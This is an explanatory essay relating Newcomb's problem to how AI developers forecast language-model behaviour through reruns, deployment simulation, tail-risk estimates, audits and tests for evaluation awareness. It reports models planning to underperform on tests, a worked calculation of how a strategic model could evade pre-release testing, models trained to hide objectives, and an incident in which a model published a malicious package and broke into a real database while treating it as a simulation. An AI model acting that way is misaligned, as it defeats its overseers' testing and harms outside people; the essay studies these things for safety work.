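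A reply to Leong's post makes a similar case for repetition. Leong had asked whether Agent Simulates Predictor is a fair problem, since the target's reward depends not only on what it chooses but also on whether its algorithm is simple enough for the predictor to follow. The reply describes a long series of these problems in which the predictor is a logical inductor and both sides can see a full record of the earlier rounds. If the target keeps following the same policy, the predictor can use the record to make up for its lack of computation and will eventually learn the policy, however complicated the target's source code is.

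### Deciding early enough to be predicted

Demski also suggested that the target can make up its mind early in its deliberation. A predictor that runs much more slowly than the target could still follow the first part of the target's thinking. If the target commits to taking one box during that part, the predictor can ignore everything the target calculates afterwards.

Kosoy found this reasonable and sketched a way to formalise it. The target repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the target's internal state and tries to simulate it. This works if the target runs only programs that the predictor has enough computation to simulate. If the target runs a more demanding program, the prediction may be wrong, and the predictor might defect by default. Over many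 rounds, the target can learn that the predictor cooperates when the target avoids such programs and cooperates. The target settles on cooperating and so stays predictable, although it could have run a program too demanding for the predictor at any time.

Vladimir Nesov had made much the same point in an earlier discussion of Agent Simulates Predictor. Another participant argued that a target searching through enough proofs will eventually find out what the predictor did, since one of those proofs is a record of the predictor's calculation. Nesov answered that the target doesn't have to search that far. It may find an early proof that the predictor will forecast one-boxing *if* the target takes one box, and act on that. It would then stop before learning the forecast, after so few steps that the weak predictor may be able to foresee its choice. On this view, the target's total computing power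 matters less than how much of it the target uses before deciding.

A variant called the limited predictor problem makes this easy to check. The predictor runs the target for N steps and assumes it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then.

| Target's choice | Decides within N steps | Takes longer than N steps |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Forecast right, target gets $1,000,000 | Forecast wrong, target gets $0 |
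| Both boxes | Forecast right, target gets $1,000 | Forecast right, target gets $1,000 |

The predictor is wrong only about a target that thinks past the limit and then takes one box. A target that knows it has passed the limit can work out that the opaque box is empty, so if it wants money it will take both boxes, as the predictor assumed. This predictor needs only N steps, however powerful the target is.

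A target that has to find a proof first can still have difficulty deciding in time. Suppose N is about a million and has no pattern, so it can only be specified by writing out its 20 binary digits. The predictor's program has to contain N, and any proof about the predictor has to quote that program, so the proof is more than 20 digits long. There are 2^20, or about 1.05 million, strings of 20 binary digits. A target that tries every proof in order of length will therefore pass the limit before it reaches the one it needs. The same is true for larger patternless values of N.

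The target can succeed if N is enormous but has a short description, such as 10^(10^(10^10)), because the proof can then be short while the limit is very large. A target with a built-in rule to take one box doesn't need a proof and finishes within a few steps.

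## Developers as predictors of their own models

The companies that build language models have nearly every advantage over them that a predictor could want. Before a release, a developer needs to know how often its new model will lie, help with crimes or misuse its tools. The model may be better than the developer's staff at many of the tasks it performs, but the staff have things that the model lacks:

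| What the developer has | What it can do with it |
|---|---|
| Copies of the model | Run the target before the target makes its real choice |
| Resets | Repeat a situation without the model remembering it |
| As many reruns as it can pay for | Measure how often the model takes each action |
| The weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Read or alter the model's activations |
| The training data | Look for what the model has learned to do |
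| Logs of real use | Find out what users ask and how earlier models replied |
| Choice of prompts | Decide which situations to test |
| The first move | Retrain the model or hold it back before it meets any users |

In ordinary use, a model has access to one conversation at a time. It can't rerun itself from a saved state, and it usually has no information about what its other copies are doing.

Even with an exact copy of its model, a developer can't be certain what the model will do. Language models' output is normally partly random, so two copies given the same input can act differently, and reruns only show how likely each action is. The developer could fix the random numbers in advance, but it still wouldn't know what users will type.

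### When a test becomes a Newcomb's problem

A developer's forecast creates something like Newcomb's problem when release or retraining depends on it and the model can know this. Release corresponds to the million dollars, and whatever the model could gain by misbehaving afterwards corresponds to the thousand. The model must also care about release, or at least act as if it did. If misbehaving is worth a tenth as much to it as release, the developer needs an accuracy of 0.55 by Lewis's formula.

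Some models already reason about the consequences of a test result. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 during a biology test. The model noted that a high score would prevent its release and planned to give some wrong answers. It then considered that the real test might be whether it would underperform on purpose, and submitted the correct answers.

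Kovařík and colleagues describe a simple version of the game. The developer tests one copy of a model and releases a second copy only if the first behaves well. If the model can't tell the test from real use, it can't choose to misbehave only after release. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, because the released copy can't remember whether it has already passed the test.

In the main example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, releases it only if it never writes insecure code in them, and then uses it 10,000 times. Suppose a bad model writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the situation. Its chance of passing is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, so the tests look very reassuring.

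But a model that wants to write as much insecure code as possible could choose a lower rate. If it does so with probability q each time and can't recognise a test, the expected number of insecure programs after release is

10,000 × q × (1 − q)^1000.

This is highest when q is about 0.1%.

| Bad model | Chance of passing the tests | Expected insecure programs after release |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves 1% of the time | 0.004% | 0.004 |
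| Chooses the best rate for itself | 37% | 3.7 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 |

These figures assume that the company notices every insecure program in the tests. If it does, a strategic model that can't recognise tests has to behave well nearly all the time. Most of the developer's power in this game depends on the model being unable to recognise a test.

Newcomb's problem is an imperfect comparison because a developer can still withdraw or retrain a model after release, while the contents of the opaque box are fixed before the target chooses. A model that expects the developer to keep monitoring it therefore has an ordinary causal reason to keep behaving well.

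### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested a very direct way to use copies and logs, which is to have an unreleased model answer messages that users sent to an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this deployment simulation. It works like this:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model and remove details that identify the users.
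2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate speech and lying about tools. They froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had made the simulation look better.

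Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is high, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a predictor could learn which ones from the previous model's record. It is harder to predict whether a rate will rise or fall. Thirteen kinds of disallowed content had rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right for seven of them (54%).

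The simulation did less well against the very simple forecast that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results don't show that simulation is better overall (p = 0.6567). Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was more accurate on eight of these but on only three of the other nine. A copy of the new model is most useful when behaviour has changed, because past rates are otherwise hard to beat as a forecast.

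Some of the individual forecasts show how much the results varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

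In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low. Using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have given a figure only about three times too low.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The replays still gave different rates from real use, although the model and the conversations were the same. Most of the largest errors therefore came from differences in the software around the model, which a simulation needs to reproduce as well as the model itself. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

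A model's surroundings are especially hard to copy when it uses tools, because its next step may depend on the state of a website or a company's files. For OpenAI's own coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. Another model, shown one real and one simulated continuation, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources.

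Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use the method with public data. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data.

The predictor in this method can be less capable than its target. GPT-5, an older model, counted the new model's misbehaviour, but it may miss instances that are too subtle for it. It would miss the same things before and after release, so the forecast could match the measured rate and still be far below the true rate.

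These are also forecasts of rates, not of single decisions. Somebody who predicted that GPT-5.4 would never commit calculator hacking would be right about 99.96% of its replies and wrong about every reply in which it did. Predicting that everybody will one-box has the same flaw. A rate is enough for a developer deciding on a release, which cares whether a million replies will contain 17 cases or 352, but a Newcomb predictor has to predict the particular case.

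If the developer has the exact conversation in advance, it can run the model on that conversation 100 times and forecast the most common choice. When 90 of the runs agree, that forecast should be right about 90% of the time. When the runs split evenly between two choices, the developer knows the model's probabilities very well but can't predict the choice better than a coin flip.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

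A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to forecast some failures before any appear. They measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it never does so during the test. They then study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries increases.

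Let Q(n) be the probability of bad behaviour that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows the rule

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten worst queries in the test. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The left side of the equation then falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the forecasts are:

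| Number of queries | Chance of bad behaviour on the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |

This developer might see no bad behaviour at all in a test of 1,000 queries, yet have good reason to expect trouble from 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. In their main set of forecasts, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also gave a model different background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error on these questions was five percentage points, but it was 14 points in the cases that matter most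 to a developer, where the model had never favoured the bad answer during the test.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make similar forecasts with a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk. They split 7,725 harmful requests into a test set (30%) and a stand-in for real use (70%), then use the test set to model the risk in the stand-in.

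Both methods assume that future queries will be like the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people will find new uses for it. They also checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the number of test queries, while real models answer billions of queries a day. The calculations can extend what a developer learns from testing a familiar kind of situation, but they don't cover situations that nobody thought to sample.

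### Searching for a hidden objective

A developer could also look for the disposition behind a model's behaviour, which might let the developer forecast the model's choices in untested situations. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find such a disposition. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the systems that rate models during training, even where those systems rewarded odd features such as chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

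Only one team was in that position, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much the extra access helped. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

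With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than this one, and one meant to push the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the result from the four teams, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give their investigator the training data, which would probably have revealed many of the behaviours. They also found that the investigator often didn't benefit from useful evidence. It sometimes didn't use a tool enough, couldn't separate the tool's signal from the noise, or failed to guess correctly from what it saw. Having the weights therefore helps only somebody intelligent enough to interpret them.

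The best tool's success also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also had the stronger training against confession. If a behaviour arises by accident, the developer can't choose how the model learns it.

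### Noticing the test

Many of these methods can fail if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability or tendency to recognise tests evaluation awareness. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025, by asking models whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nine models reached an AUC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

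Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three company families they tested, the newest model did best.

At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues gave copies of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each was a test. The copies recognised 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests, depending on the type, and wrongly labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

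Suppose a model with this ability misbehaves only when it classifies a conversation as real. It would behave well in at least 98.9% of traditional tests but could misbehave in nearly 95% of real conversations. Deployment simulation makes this strategy much harder. The copies flagged at most 14% of replayed conversations as tests, no more than 2.6 times the rate for real ones, so the model would classify most replays as real and misbehave during testing.

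A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the test. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. These remarks are an unreliable warning for developers because they can become rarer as the model gets better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

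A developer with access to the weights can look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on the activations of all six models it examined could distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUC above 0.7. That is better than guessing, but not accurate enough to establish whether a model recognised any particular test.

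A model may be able to tell that a conversation is replayed, because a different model wrote the earlier replies. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' past replies and asked the models whether they had written it. When the text contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences, the model noticed in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and it never denied writing a reply that was its own. When asked in the most effective way, it noticed 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

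This ability varies widely with the setting. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could tell its own work from another model's in programming tasks but was near chance in ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the clues were accidental, such as hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added. OpenAI's replays mostly use ordinary chats, so a model's ability to detect another model's replies could in principle have distorted the results. But the rates measured from GPT-5.4's replies differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 between GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's own, which suggests that another model's replies weren't the main problem.

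### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

A developer's other worry is that the model may know things about itself that nobody else can find out. Felix Binder and colleagues published an influential test of this in 2024. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers and a second model to predict the same features from the same data. The first model did better. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a 2026 review, the reasoning behind the test is that an outsider with the same information should do equally well unless the model has some private access to itself.

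Others think that similarity explains the result, because a model is best at predicting the models most like it, and it is most like itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, because they have access to the concepts they have learned, but he doesn't think the experiments show that models have any awareness of their own processing.

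A developer can make predictions without knowing where this advantage comes from. If it comes from similarity, a copy of the model has it too, and the developer can make as many copies as it likes. The developer can ask a copy for a forecast, or run the copy and observe its behavior.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge the temperature used to generate a sentence. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the effects on the other's answers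 as well as the other model did.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found evidence for private access using a different method. The researchers asked models to explain their answers, then measured how much each explanation helped other models predict what the first model would do next. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by outside models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from written reasoning that only the model itself could see, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first.

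Models can also report facts about themselves that outsiders can't guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using random preferences. The models could then report those preferences fairly accurately, while ordinary models guessed no better than chance. The training may simply have stored a fact about the preferences that the model could look up. Unlike outsiders, the developer who chose the preferences already knew them.

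The broadest test so far favours outsiders. Across nine sets of behavioural tests, *Strangers to Themselves* compared models' forecasts of their own behaviour with several alternatives:

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, with its own past results | 0.19 |
| Another model, with the same past results | 0.28 |
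| The model, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI systems in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself made its forecasts more flattering but no more accurate. Given only a description, models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI systems in general. Training a model on its own record improved some of its forecasts but also changed its behaviour, so the forecasts partly described how it behaved before the training.

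*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that a model can have private access to information about itself on some tasks, but not on all of them and not reliably. Poor self-knowledge in the model helps the developer in a Newcomb-like case because, in Hoang's terms, when a model can't foresee its own behaviour, the developer can learn a great deal about it from logs and reruns.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

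Developers usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. In several cases, Claude models did real damage while describing the situation as a simulation in their written reasoning. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents that began as hacking exercises. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

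In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a real company's database. Throughout, the model mostly described the internet in its reasoning as an elaborate simulation.

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. Its answers therefore depended heavily on what it had already been doing, and a developer who had tested it only on isolated pieces would have badly misjudged how it would behave.

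Anthropic then restarted copies of the model at chosen points and edited what it saw to find out what would have changed the outcome. Researchers added stronger signs that the system was real just before the model decided to upload the package. The share of runs in which the model recognized in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

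A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A predictor therefore needs to know how recently the model received its instructions, as well as their content.

In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into an outside system, then stopped after identifying the system as real. When Anthropic reran the model from the same part of the transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. Even a predictor with a perfect copy of the model would therefore have been wrong, because the best available forecast was that the attack would continue.

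These reruns came after the damage. Anthropic says its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, and that it had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. The company could have run that test as often as it liked, but nobody had thought of it. Choosing what the target sees is useful only if the predictor can think of the situations that matter, which is one thing more intelligence would help with.

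Anthropic has since built such tests. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. The thought of being in a simulation can be a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but the Claude models' reasoning used it to excuse the harmful action on the grounds that nobody real would get hurt.

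In the new tests, the models were right that the situation was fake, so Anthropic is cautious about what the percentages imply for real systems. Anthropic could get a better forecast by letting an unreleased model act on real computers. But the test could then cause the harm the developer is trying to predict, as Williams and colleagues point out about live tools.
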